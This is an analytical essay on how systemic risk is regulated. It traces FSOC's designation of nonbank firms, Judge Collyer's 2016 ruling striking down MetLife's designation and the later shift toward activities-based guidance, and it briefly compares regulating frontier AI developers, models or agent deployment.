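# Naming Firms or Regulating Activities: Systemic Risk from the MetLife Case to Frontier AI

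## Two ways to aim a rule at systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm, market or technology spreads and damages the wider system that depends on it. Governments can try to limit it by regulating firms or activities. Entity-based regulation applies to particular firms because of characteristics such as their size, links to other firms or role in a market, and it covers everything those firms do. Activity-based regulation applies to a particular activity, such as mortgage lending or derivatives trading, whoever carries it out. Financial regulators use both, and they disagree about which should come first.

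In the United States, the modern form of that disagreement dates from 2010, when Congress responded to the financial crisis of 2007–2009 by passing the Dodd-Frank Act. The act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a council of financial regulators, and gave it one power aimed at firms and another aimed at activities. In 2013 and 2014, FSOC used its power over firms to designate three insurance groups and the finance arm of General Electric as systemically important, which subjected them to extra duties. A federal court threw out the designation of one of the insurers, MetLife, in 2016, and FSOC had withdrawn the other three designations by the end of 2018. FSOC's 2019 guidance put activities first, its 2023 guidance put the two approaches on an equal footing, and a 2026 proposal would put activities first again. Lawmakers who worry about advanced AI now face a version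 of the same choice.

### How trouble spreads

In 2009 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB, which coordinates national regulators) gave the G20 governments a definition of systemic risk in finance. According to Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance*, they defined it as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services. Past crises show two ways this happens.

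Systemic risk can begin with a single firm. A finance company might borrow money it must repay within days and put it into loans that take months to sell. Once its lenders doubt it, each has a reason to demand cash before the others do, because the cash will run out. The company sells what it can at whatever price it can get, and defaults if that raises too little. *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) distinguishes two channels through which the damage spreads. In the counterparty channel, the firms that lent to the company or traded with it lose what it owes them. In the asset liquidation channel, its sales push down the price of whatever it held, and other owners of the same assets lose money even if they never dealt with it. The American insurer AIG came close to this kind of collapse in 2008. It had sold credit default swaps (contracts that insure against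 losses on bonds) and had also lent securities in return for cash. Holders of the swaps demanded collateral at the same time as the borrowers of its securities wanted their cash back, and the government rescued AIG.

Systemic risk can also come from many firms that do the same thing, even if none of them is large. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* gives the example of the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which more than 1,000 smaller lenders failed. Even if no firm fails, prices fall for everyone when enough firms hold the same assets and sell them in the same week.

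In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the BIS, Crockett (2000) judged that costly crises come more often from exposures that many institutions share than from the knock-on effects of one failure. The 2008 crisis complicates that judgement but does not overturn it. Individual firms did the visible damage, but Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG were all heavily exposed to American mortgages. Kress and colleagues, who want regulators to keep naming firms, accept that a large failure generally becomes systemic only when the firms around it are already too weak to absorb the loss. Shared exposures and single-firm failures therefore often contribute to the same crisis, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which kind of rule would have prevented it.

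### One firm's soundness and the whole system's

Crockett's speech also gives the standard terms for the purpose of a rule. Microprudential regulation tries to make each institution less likely to fail, chiefly to protect its depositors. Macroprudential regulation tries to limit the harm financial distress does to the economy as a whole. He compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A macroprudential regulator cares how the whole portfolio performs, while a microprudential regulator gives equal and separate weight to each security in it.

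A microprudential regulator would tolerate the same chance of insolvency at every bank, while a macroprudential regulator would tolerate a smaller chance at banks whose failure would hurt more people. The macroprudential regulator would also consider how likely several banks are to fail together.

Crockett gave two reasons not to rely on keeping every firm sound. First, preventing every failure is more protection than the system needs, since an occasional failure does little harm and the threat of failure disciplines managers. Second, conduct that keeps one firm safe can hurt the system when all firms adopt it. It is prudent for one bank to tighten its lending in a recession, but when all banks do so at once, the recession deepens and more of their existing borrowers default.

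Crockett distinguished macroprudential from microprudential regulation more by purpose than by instruments. On that distinction, designation uses microprudential tools for a macroprudential end. A designated firm faces capital requirements, liquidity requirements and stress tests, much as a bank does, but regulators impose them because its failure would harm others. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) makes the general point that regulators have to set such tools by looking at the whole system but apply them institution by institution, so they need some way to work out how much of the system's risk each institution accounts for. Much of the argument over designation is about whether anyone can do that reliably.

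A rule's purpose and its target are separate questions, and confusing them has made the debate less clear. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, classify a requirement's target by what regulators consider when they decide how strict to make it. The requirement is activity-based if they consider only the activity, and entity-based if they consider more than one part of the firm's balance sheet. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it ties the bank's funding to its loans. These examples from Borio and colleagues show that all four combinations of target and purpose exist.

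| | Microprudential | Macroprudential |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity-based** | Minimum capital for every bank | Extra capital for banks whose failure would damage the system |
| **Activity-based** | The same operating standards for every payments provider | Stricter standards for providers with a larger share of payments |

Borio and colleagues point out that an activity-based rule with a macroprudential purpose has to be stricter for whoever dominates the activity, so it too treats competitors unequally. This makes the bottom right cell surprising, because people often defend activity-based rules by saying they treat all competitors alike.

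They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that activity-based rules fit when an activity can fail even if the firms performing it survive, and when a regulator can make it safe without looking at the rest of the firm. Entity-based rules fit when the failure of firms would make the activity fail too. They think the second situation is common in finance, because heavy borrowing and the mismatch between debts that come due quickly and assets that are slow to turn into cash both arise from combinations of activities.

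### The two powers Congress gave FSOC

FSOC has ten voting members, generally the heads of the federal financial agencies, and five nonvoting members, according to the *Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie* (2024), testimony by a former Treasury official. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council.

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives FSOC power over individual firms. FSOC may place a financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Such a company is often called a nonbank SIFI, for "systemically important financial institution", although the phrase is not in the Act. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, contains two alternative standards. FSOC may act if "material financial distress" at the company (a condition close to failure) could threaten US financial stability. It may also act if the nature, scope,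 size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could pose that threat, even if the company is in no danger of failing. Despite the word "activities", this second standard is still an entity-based power, since a decision under it binds one named company. FSOC based all four of its designations on the distress standard and never tested those firms against the other.

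A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the serving members, including the chair. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes, and the Treasury Secretary, as chair, has a veto. The members must consider ten listed factors, including the company's borrowing, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it. They may also consider any other "risk-related" factor they think appropriate. The outcome of MetLife's lawsuit depended partly on what that list requires.

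Section 120 gives FSOC a much weaker power over activities. If FSOC finds that an activity could spread serious credit or liquidity problems among financial firms or markets, it can recommend new standards, including a ban, after consulting the responsible agencies and inviting public comment. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must adopt those standards, adopt similar ones that FSOC accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. FSOC reports the outcome to Congress. If no agency regulates the company concerned, FSOC can only recommend that Congress legislate.

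FSOC can bind a firm with its own vote, but it needs another agency's agreement to bind an activity. Section 120 also requires FSOC to consider costs to long-term economic growth, which section 113 does not list by name. The Congressional Research Service found only one use of the power over activities. In 2012 FSOC recommended changes to the rules for money market funds, which investors treat much like bank accounts. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its own reforms, which Kress and colleagues describe as less stringent than the options FSOC had put forward.

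### A worked example with insurers

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between the two targets. Suppose ten insurers each own $40bn of the same corporate bonds and have sold policies that customers can cash in at short notice. Interest rates jump, customers want their money, and every insurer has to sell a quarter of its bonds, so the market has to absorb $100bn. Now replace the ten with one insurer that owns $400bn of the bonds and has sold the same policies. It also sells a quarter, and the market again has to absorb $100bn. If the price falls by 1% for every $20bn sold, then in both cases it falls by 5% and a pension fund that holds $60bn of the bonds loses $3bn.

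A rule that names every insurer with more than $50bn in assets would cover the giant but none of the ten. Size is a natural criterion for such a rule. The background paper to the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) reports a survey of 27 central banks, which with few exceptions ranked size as by far the most important sign of systemic importance, with interconnectedness second. Fewer of them ranked size first for institutions once the crisis had begun. The regulator in the example could lower the line to $30bn to cover the ten, but the rule would then also cover every other insurer of that size, including those that have sold no such policies.

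An activity-based rule covers both cases. Suppose it requires anyone who sells policies of this kind to keep a tenth of the assets behind them in cash. Each small insurer then meets $4bn of its customers' demands from cash and sells $6bn of bonds, so the ten sell $60bn in total. The giant meets $40bn from cash and also sells $60bn.

The example depends on the ten selling together. If each had an independent 5% chance of a forced sale in a given year, the chance that all ten would have to sell in the same year would be about one in ten trillion. With a shared trigger such as an interest rate shock, it could be close to 5%. The ten are dangerous as a group because they made the same promise and backed it with the same assets, so it makes sense to regulate the promise. That might be difficult in the United States, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that if FSOC found an insurance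 activity systemically risky, arguably no federal agency would have jurisdiction over it.

Activity-based rules can also miss the risk that arises when several activities rely on the same cash. Suppose another company has $80bn in long-term loans, $20bn in cash and $10bn of its shareholders' money to absorb losses. In a bad week, it could have to hand over $15bn in collateral on its derivatives contracts, and lenders could refuse to renew $20bn of its short-term funding. The company passes a rule on lending because its borrowers are sound. It also passes a rule requiring enough cash for the worst collateral call on its derivatives, and another requiring enough cash to repay its short-term funding. But if both demands arrive in the same week, it needs $35bn. To raise the missing $15bn, it sells $30bn of loans at half their value. The $15bn loss exceeds its shareholders' $10bn, so the company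 is insolvent.

A careful regulator could close this gap by requiring a separate pool of cash for each activity. But that works only for activities the regulator has listed, and Kress and colleagues doubt that anyone can list them in advance, since firms keep inventing new forms of short-term borrowing. Separate pools also do nothing about losses that compound each other. Their example is a firm that insures other investors against a company's default while owning a large amount of that company's bonds. A supervisor responsible for the whole firm can add these exposures up, but naming the firm only gives the supervisor the authority to do so and doesn't ensure that it happens.

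The IMF (2014) drew the choice as a grid, with types of firm down the side and types of activity along the top. An entity-based rule covers a row and an activity-based rule covers a column. Business can move outside the first by shifting to another kind of firm, and outside the second by shifting to another kind of activity.

### The same question in AI

For AI, the row in that grid would be the frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Laws can identify such companies by their revenue, spending or computation, and impose duties on the whole company. The column would be an activity such as running autonomous agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. Duties would then fall on whoever runs an agent, often a deployer, meaning a firm or person who uses a system without having trained it.

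AI rules can also target the model itself, which is neither a firm nor an activity and is missing from the grid. Model-based regulation starts from a property of the model, commonly its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. One developer makes a model, and any number of small deployers may then run it. If the model has a serious flaw, all of them have the flaw at once, much as the ten insurers all held the same bonds, except that here the shared exposure has a single source that a regulator can find. Financial regulators, however, can learn from past crises how damage spreads, while AI lawmakers have far less evidence to work from. They have to decide whether legal duties should attach to the company that trains a model, to the model, or to what people do with it, and whether any one of these would be enough on its own.

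## MetLife against FSOC: the designation and why the court struck it down

In April 2012, after three rounds of public comment, FSOC published a rule and guidance on how it would decide which firms to designate. MetLife later won its lawsuit largely because FSOC had not followed that guidance.

FSOC planned to work in three stages. In Stage 1 it would apply six numerical thresholds to a broad group of financial companies to find those most likely to qualify for designation. In Stage 2 it would study those companies more closely, mostly using information from public sources and other regulators. A company would learn it was under review only if it reached Stage 3, when it could submit evidence and ask for a hearing. FSOC would then vote on a proposed designation, consider the company's objections and vote again.

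FSOC also sorted the ten factors listed in the Dodd-Frank Act into six categories. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the opinion that decided the lawsuit, Collyer (2016) quoted FSOC's explanation of each category. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over a company's services) concerned the harm that a company's distress would do to others. Leverage (how much the company had borrowed), liquidity risk and maturity mismatch (how easily it could run short of cash), and existing regulatory scrutiny concerned the company's own vulnerability to distress. FSOC wrote that companies with high leverage, a high degree of liquidity risk and little supervision "are more likely to be more vulnerable to financial distress".

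The guidance also defined two phrases from the Act. A company is in "material financial distress" when it is in imminent danger of insolvency or default. A "threat to the financial stability of the United States" exists if financial markets would work so badly that the broader economy would suffer significant damage. FSOC expected trouble to spread through the two channels that Kress and colleagues describe, which it called exposure and asset liquidation, or through the loss of a critical service that no other firm could readily supply.

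### The four designated firms

FSOC made all four of its designations under this guidance.

| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC rescinded it, with some members dissenting |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC rescinded it after the company had shed much of its business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC rescinded it after a review |
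| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court rescinded it |

AIG and GE Capital did not request a hearing, according to Insurance Journal (2014). Prudential contested its designation before FSOC, lost, and decided not to sue. FSOC must re-examine every designation at least once a year, so all three companies could still have theirs removed without suing.

AIG's release split the Financial Stability Oversight Council. In the members' published views, one supporter of the decision accused the dissenters of wanting to brand AIG with a "scarlet letter" because of its history. The same member called the whole designation process "arbitrary and capricious", the legal phrase for an agency decision that a court should strike down.

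### How FSOC thought MetLife could spread harm

Until February 2013 the Federal Reserve supervised the whole MetLife group because MetLife owned a bank. When MetLife sold the bank and gave up its status as a bank holding company, that supervision ended and the company became eligible for designation. FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it had reached Stage 3 of its review. MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material, and its representatives met the staff of FSOC's member agencies 12 times before the council proposed a designation in September 2014. The council voted nine to one for the final designation on 18 December.

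The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2014) publicly explained its reasons, leaving out MetLife's confidential information. MetLife had $909bn in assets and was the largest publicly traded insurer in the United States. FSOC's main brief in the lawsuit, the *Memorandum in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2015), emphasized the company's dealings in the capital markets rather than its ordinary life insurance.

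Two of those dealings resembled short-term borrowing. MetLife lent out securities in return for cash, as AIG had done before 2008, and owed the borrowers about $30bn, of which they could claim about $8bn within one business day. MetLife also sold funding agreements, which are promises to repay a sum with interest, to specially created companies that paid for them by issuing notes to investors. The investors were in effect lending to MetLife, and some could stop at short notice.

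The exposure argument was that MetLife's distress would hurt the firms it owed money to. FSOC counted about $52bn in funding agreements and similar obligations, $16bn in long-term debt and $5bn in derivatives liabilities, besides the securities lending. Money market funds held more than half of the short-term notes backed by MetLife's funding agreements. FSOC calculated that a default could push as many as 65 of these funds below the $1 a share that investors expect to get back. In the financial crisis, a similar fall at one fund had led investors to pull money out of others. Policyholders could lose money too. State guaranty associations, which compensate the customers of failed insurers, could collect at most $2.9bn a year nationwide for life insurance and $3.4bn for annuities, while MetLife's largest insurance subsidiary alone had about $396bn in assets.

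In FSOC's asset liquidation argument, three groups could demand cash from MetLife: borrowers of its securities, investors holding about $35bn of notes backed by funding agreements, and policyholders, who could withdraw about $49bn with little or no penalty. These claims totalled about $114bn, although the notes fell due at different times. To meet them, MetLife might have had to sell some of its $108bn in American corporate bonds and its $70bn in mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities. FSOC estimated that its corporate bonds equalled more than four days of average trading in the entire market, and its asset-backed securities more than 12 days. Other life insurers owned similar assets, so a fall in prices would hurt them too, and their customers might start to withdraw money.

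Insurers have a defence against this that banks lack. MetLife could delay many withdrawals for up to six months, and state regulators could freeze them. FSOC accepted that delays could slow asset sales considerably, but argued that MetLife would hesitate to use this power because doing so would reveal that it was in trouble. It also argued that note holders and securities borrowers would then leave faster, and that customers of other insurers might fear a freeze of their own. This argument seems more convincing for professional investors, who watch for such signals, than for households that would give up guaranteed benefits by cashing in a policy.

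MetLife's record in the financial crisis was inconclusive. Its bank borrowed from one Federal Reserve emergency programme 19 times, for a total of $18.9bn, and the company used two other government programmes. It also raised money from private investors between April 2008 and July 2009. FSOC treated the episode as a sign of how far the value of MetLife's investments could fall, but did not claim that the company had come close to failing.

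FSOC claimed that if MetLife came close to failure when markets and the economy were already weak, the damage could be severe. It wrote that it had not concluded that MetLife was in distress or likely to be. It did not rely on the loss of a critical service, because it thought other firms could replace most of MetLife's services.

### The insurance expert's dissent

State regulators are the main supervisors of American insurers, and only one of FSOC's ten voting seats is reserved for someone with insurance expertise. Roy Woodall, a former Kentucky insurance regulator, held that seat. Woodall (2015) pointed out in *Testimony of S. Roy Woodall, Jr* that the other voting members, apart from the Treasury Secretary, were all federal financial regulators. He voted "present" when the council proposed to designate MetLife and cast the only vote against the final decision.

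MetLife's *Final Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2015), the company's main brief, records one of Woodall's objections, that the council had refused to take an activities-based approach to MetLife's capital markets business. NAIC (2015), the association of state insurance regulators, told Congress that its own non-voting representative on the council had also opposed the designations of both MetLife and Prudential. NAIC wanted FSOC to defer more to the council's insurance experts.

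These objections carry most weight on questions such as how policyholders behave and what state regulators can do in an emergency. But the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, who voted for designation, had at least as much relevant experience as the objectors in judging whether the bond market could absorb MetLife's sales.

Woodall's preference for regulating activities was appealing because FSOC itself blamed a few activities. A rule on funding agreements or securities lending would have covered every insurer that engaged in them. But FSOC found that MetLife had issued about 75% of the longer-term notes backed by American life insurers' funding agreements in the first half of 2013. A rule on those notes would have fallen mostly on MetLife, so it might have differed little from designating the company. FSOC could also only have recommended a rule, not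 imposed it, and perhaps no federal agency could have adopted it.

### Was MetLife the kind of company FSOC could designate?

MetLife sued in January 2015, the only one of the four designated companies to do so. The case went to Rosemary Collyer, a federal district judge in Washington. The Act allowed her to set the designation aside only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, judges decide whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation, not whether they would have made the same decision. The test favours the government, but MetLife won.

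The court rejected MetLife's first argument, that it was not eligible for designation. FSOC can designate a nonbank company only if the company is "predominantly engaged in financial activities", meaning that at least 85% of its revenues come from activities that banking law classes as financial, or at least 85% of its assets are related to such activities. These activities include insurance, but MetLife argued that insurance sold abroad did not count because the relevant law refers to insurance "in any State". More than 30% of its assets and more than 25% of its revenues were foreign, so on MetLife's reading it would have met neither threshold.

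FSOC replied that MetLife had told the Federal Reserve the opposite in 2000. To gain the advantages of being a financial holding company, it had certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were engaged in financial activities. Collyer rejected MetLife's argument, finding that the company had raised some of its points too late and that they were wrong anyway. At the very least, its foreign insurance subsidiaries were assets "related to" its American financial business, which was all that the asset test required. The ruling therefore confirmed that FSOC's power extended to a large insurer.

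### Vulnerability

Collyer's first reason for striking down the designation was that FSOC had abandoned part of its guidance. In 2012 FSOC had written that three of its six categories would assess a company's vulnerability to distress. In the MetLife decision it used all six to assess how distress would affect others, yet it insisted throughout that it had changed nothing. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency may change its policy, but it has to show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons.

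FSOC's main answer, which Collyer quoted from its brief, was that the features that make a company vulnerable also make its distress dangerous to others. There is much truth in this, since a company that has borrowed heavily is more likely to fail and its failure leaves more lenders with losses. But a company's vulnerability and the harm its distress would cause are still separate questions, and FSOC had promised to consider both. It considered only how MetLife's debts and short-term funding would affect others once the company was in trouble.

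FSOC also said that assessing vulnerability did not mean estimating the probability of distress. Collyer disagreed because she thought the words "more likely to be more vulnerable" committed FSOC to evaluating likelihood. FSOC's position was better than she allowed. An inspector can find that a wooden house is more vulnerable to fire than a brick one without estimating the chance of a fire. FSOC could have judged MetLife's fragility in a similar way, but it did not.

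At the hearing, FSOC's lawyer added that the council had explained any change in its position by saying that MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. Collyer held that this argument came too late. She also found that FSOC had used those words in a dispute about what the Act required, never as a reason for departing from the guidance.

FSOC had a stronger argument under the Act itself. The Act's test is whether distress at a company "could pose a threat", which seems to take the distress as given. MetLife argued that the Act also required FSOC to assess vulnerability. Collyer based her ruling on the guidance and accepted that FSOC had authority to interpret the Act. On this finding, FSOC could have avoided defeat by amending the guidance and explaining the change before it designated MetLife.

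Macey (2015), testifying to Congress while the case was pending, argued that risk by definition involves probability and that FSOC had refused to consider whether its scenarios were even remotely likely. FSOC's public explanation partly answers this objection. FSOC wrote that crises are hard to predict and that Congress had asked it to identify threats before they occurred. A regulator who must first show that a company is likely to fail may end up acting only when the company is already failing. This is a reason not to demand a precise forecast, but it doesn't justify ignoring how fragile a company is.

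### Projected losses

Collyer's second reason was that FSOC never estimated the damage. FSOC's own definition of a threat to financial stability required severe harm to financial markets and significant damage to the economy. FSOC had added up what other firms stood to lose if MetLife paid them nothing, then assumed the losses would be large enough to meet that definition. For example, investors held $30.6bn of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements, and FSOC wrote that they "could sustain losses". It did not say how much they would lose or which of them could not absorb the loss.

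If those investors eventually recovered 80% of their money, they would lose about $6bn. Whether that mattered would depend on how the loss was distributed. Large banks might absorb it fairly easily between them, while a few funds that had promised their investors full repayment might not. FSOC took a step towards this kind of analysis with its figure for money market funds, but it gave only the number of funds that could be in trouble, not what would happen next.

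MetLife had complained that FSOC ignored $48.7bn of collateral, which creditors could keep if the company defaulted. FSOC answered that collateral does not remove the danger, because creditors who seize it may sell it. The collateral that protects creditors from loss in the exposure channel therefore increases the risk in the asset liquidation channel.

This reasoning is economically sound, and it is close to what went wrong in 2008. But Collyer saw that it undermined FSOC's use of its figures. If collateral shifts the harm from exposures to asset sales, FSOC should have lowered its estimate of exposures and raised its estimate of the harm from sales. Instead it counted the full amount as exposure, treated the sales as an additional danger, and quantified neither effect.

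FSOC also argued that total exposures were useful for measuring how interconnected MetLife was and for comparing it with other companies, though it said they were not estimates of expected losses. Collyer replied that this reasoning fitted the Act's alternative standard, which does not depend on distress. FSOC had instead chosen the standard that required it to show how MetLife's distress would lead to wider damage.

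FSOC's strongest defence was that courts ordinarily defer to an expert agency's predictions. No one can say exactly how investors will behave in a panic, and a court that demanded a reliable forecast would make designation impossible. Collyer accepted that agencies may predict, but wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." A rough range of losses, with the assumptions behind it, might have been enough. Her criticism of FSOC's reasoning is persuasive, particularly on exposures. She is less persuasive in calling the problem another unexplained change of policy, since FSOC had never promised in the guidance to calculate losses in any particular way, and it repeated its definition of a threat in the MetLife decision.

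### The cost of designation

Collyer's last reason was that FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company said that new capital requirements and other rules would cost it billions of dollars, force it to raise prices and perhaps drive it out of some markets. FSOC argued that no law required it to consider these costs.

Six months after the designation, the Supreme Court decided *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015). The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate power plants only if regulation was "appropriate and necessary". The agency had estimated that its rules would cost $9.6bn a year but treated cost as irrelevant to the decision to regulate. The court held that "appropriate" naturally includes cost. Collyer applied the same reasoning to the Dodd-Frank Act, because the Act requires FSOC to consider ten listed factors and any other "risk-related"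 factors it "deems appropriate".

FSOC argued that Congress had expressly required regulators to weigh costs and benefits elsewhere in the Dodd-Frank Act, but not for designation. Collyer answered that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Michigan*. Even so, FSOC's argument was stronger. The Clean Air Act used "appropriate" to describe the decision to regulate, while the Dodd-Frank Act uses it to describe the additional risk factors FSOC chooses to consider, which leaves much more to FSOC's judgement. Congress also required FSOC to consider costs to economic growth when it recommends rules for an activity, so the omission from section 113 looks deliberate.

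FSOC next argued that the cost to a company is not "risk-related" because it has nothing to do with whether the company's distress would threaten the financial system. Collyer replied that under FSOC's own guidance, the relevant risks included the risk that the company would get into distress. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it weaker, and FSOC had never responded. This is the best part of her reasoning on cost, but it depends on her finding about vulnerability. If FSOC had properly abandoned assessing vulnerability, the link between cost and risk would have been much weaker.

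Finally, FSOC argued that it was too early to estimate costs because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules that would apply to MetLife. This was a real difficulty, especially since Congress had recently given the Federal Reserve more freedom to adapt its capital rules to insurers. But the same uncertainty applied to the benefits, which FSOC had assumed. FSOC had also called cost irrelevant rather than saying it would consider cost later, and a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time.

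The cost finding was the most open of the three to challenge on appeal. Collyer acknowledged that earlier decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington supported FSOC, although she doubted that they had survived *Michigan*. But reversing her on cost alone would not have saved the designation, because she held that either of FSOC's departures from its guidance was enough to invalidate the designation.

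### What Collyer left undecided

Collyer's order of 30 March 2016 rescinded the designation and entered judgment for MetLife. She decided that FSOC had not given adequate reasons for designating the company, not that MetLife was safe or that a life insurer could never threaten the financial system. She also ruled that MetLife was eligible for designation, which implies that FSOC can designate insurers.

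She also did not rule on MetLife's claims that FSOC wrongly assumed state regulators would be ineffective, relied on speculation about a rush to withdraw money, used unconstitutional procedures, and gave too little thought to alternatives to designation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a brief supporting MetLife that FSOC should have considered an activities-based approach. Collyer did not rule on that argument either, so the case is not a precedent for requiring regulators to try addressing activities before they designate a firm.

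The opinion did not prevent FSOC from trying again. FSOC could have either assessed MetLife's vulnerability or openly changed its guidance, then estimated losses and weighed the cost. It could also have used the Act's alternative standard, which Collyer had said suited its reasoning about interconnectedness. But her ruling made designation harder to defend, because any future decision would have to explain more fully how one company's distress could cause damage across the economy. Paul, Weiss' *Resistance Is Not Always Futile* (2016), a law firm's note on the case, warned that the ruling could seriously hamper future designations if it stood. A regulator who had to justify naming a particular AI developer could face a similar demand for explanation.

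The government appealed within two weeks, and MetLife defended the ruling that August in its *Brief for Appellee* (2016). The appeal was still pending when the Trump administration took office in January 2017 and a new Treasury Secretary became FSOC's chair. In January 2018 the government and MetLife agreed to end the case, and the appeals court dismissed it without ruling on Collyer's reasoning. Her decision permanently freed MetLife from the 2014 designation, but it does not bind other judges on vulnerability, losses or cost.

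## The case for dealing with activities first

The Trump administration, which gave up the MetLife appeal, also wanted FSOC to stop looking at companies first. In April 2017 President Trump told the Treasury to review how FSOC chose firms for designation, and the Treasury published its report, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Designations* (2017), that November. In December a Treasury official told the council that it should give priority to an approach based on activities or whole industries, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018). ICI (2017), the trade body for American investment funds, praised the Treasury for calling designation a "blunt instrument". Its members had a stake in the matter because FSOC had earlier considered whether large fund managers were systemically important.

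FSOC unanimously adopted the Treasury's position in December 2019, according to RegReport's *Guidance 'transforms' non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). It would name a company only if a risk "cannot be adequately addressed through an activities-based approach" (quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). A later council dropped that order of priority in 2023. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in February 2026 that the Treasury was "moving back" to the 2019 approach, according to CREFC's *Treasury Secretary Bessent Testifies at FSOC Oversight Hearings* (2026). On 25 March, FSOC voted unanimously to propose guidance restoring that approach. In U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, Bessent said the council would "focus first on risks that arise from specific activities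 and practices across markets" instead of singling out firms.

Bessent's council would keep designation as a last resort, but some members would go further. In Atkins (2026), *Remarks At The US Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting*, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported the proposal but called the power to designate nonbanks "ill-advised and flawed from the start". He thought only Congress could fix it.

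### Why start with activities?

FSOC's main argument, in the Federal Register (2026), is that an activities-based approach is better suited to risks that arise when several firms follow similar practices, as they often do. The ten insurers in the earlier example, each too small to be named, are the simplest case. FSOC also noted that firms do not fully account for the damage they do to others. An insurer that sells bonds in a hurry bears its own losses but not those of the pension fund that owns the same bonds. That is a reason to regulate, but it doesn't favour activities over designation, which also makes a firm take more account of the harm its failure would do.

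The competition argument is that designating one firm can move business to less protected rivals. Suppose two insurers each have $10bn of the same annuity outstanding, and FSOC designates one of them. The designated insurer has to replace $400m of debt with shareholders' money. If shareholders expect a return of 10% and lenders accept 5%, the change costs $20m a year, or 0.2% of the value of its annuities. If the insurer passes that on, some customers will buy from its rival, which has no extra capital. If $4bn of business moves, the two companies together have sold as many annuities as before, but more of them are with the less protected insurer. FSOC warned in the Federal Register that market shares and prices could shift "for reasons unrelated to efficiency or product quality".

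FSOC confined that warning to "similarly situated" firms. An insurer forty times the size of its rival would do much more damage if it failed, so a higher cost for the larger insurer reflects a real difference. MetLife had few close rivals in one of the activities that worried FSOC, issuing longer-term notes backed by funding agreements. The competition argument is therefore strong against naming one of several similar companies but weak against naming a company that dominates its market.

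Opponents of designation also argue that when the government declares that a company's failure would endanger the financial system, lenders may conclude that it will not let the company fail. They may then lend more cheaply and pay less attention to how the company uses the money. That would defeat one of FSOC's statutory purposes, which is to end the expectation that the government will shield investors from losses.

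FSOC's own proposal instead lists "the loss of any implicit 'too big to fail' subsidy" among the possible benefits of designation. FSOC presumably thinks that lenders already expect the government to rescue a giant insurer, as it rescued AIG, and that designation makes the company hold more capital and so rely less on that expectation. Designation could strengthen or weaken the subsidy, and we can't tell from the record of four companies which effect is larger. But MetLife went to court to escape designation, and GE Capital shed much of its business before FSOC released it. They would have had little reason to do so if designation had brought cheap funding worth more than the cost of the rules.

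FSOC expects an activities-based approach to reduce the movement of risk from more regulated to less regulated parts of the economy. If a rule applies to an annuity whichever insurer sells it, customers have less to gain by changing insurer, although firms can redesign a product to escape the rule.

Defenders of this approach add that expert regulators already exist. FSOC made this argument in its 2019 guidance, saying that agencies such as the SEC generally know more than it does about the companies, products and markets they oversee. Jonathan Gould, who as Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks, made the same case in March 2026. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* quotes him in favour of dealing with risks "at their source", with the help of primary regulators. He also doubted that regulating a company as if it were a bank would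 always reduce the risk it posed. Gould had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer.

The point about expertise has some force for insurance. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the March meeting lists nine voting members as present, and none of them held the seat reserved for an insurance expert. State regulators know far more about how policyholders behave. But their first duty is to those policyholders, and a fall in the price of other investors' bonds is not obviously their concern. Some activities also lack a regulator with enough power to act, which is a central argument for keeping designation.

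### How the 2026 proposal would work

FSOC would begin by monitoring markets for products, activities or practices that could cause harm. It would look for seven kinds of vulnerability:

- heavy borrowing
- reliance on short-term funding
- asset prices that could fall sharply
- links between firms
- operational failures
- dependence on a few providers
- obstacles to economic growth and economic security

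The list that FSOC adopted in 2023 included "destabilizing activities." The new proposal would remove this category because FSOC considers it poorly defined and the reasoning behind it circular.

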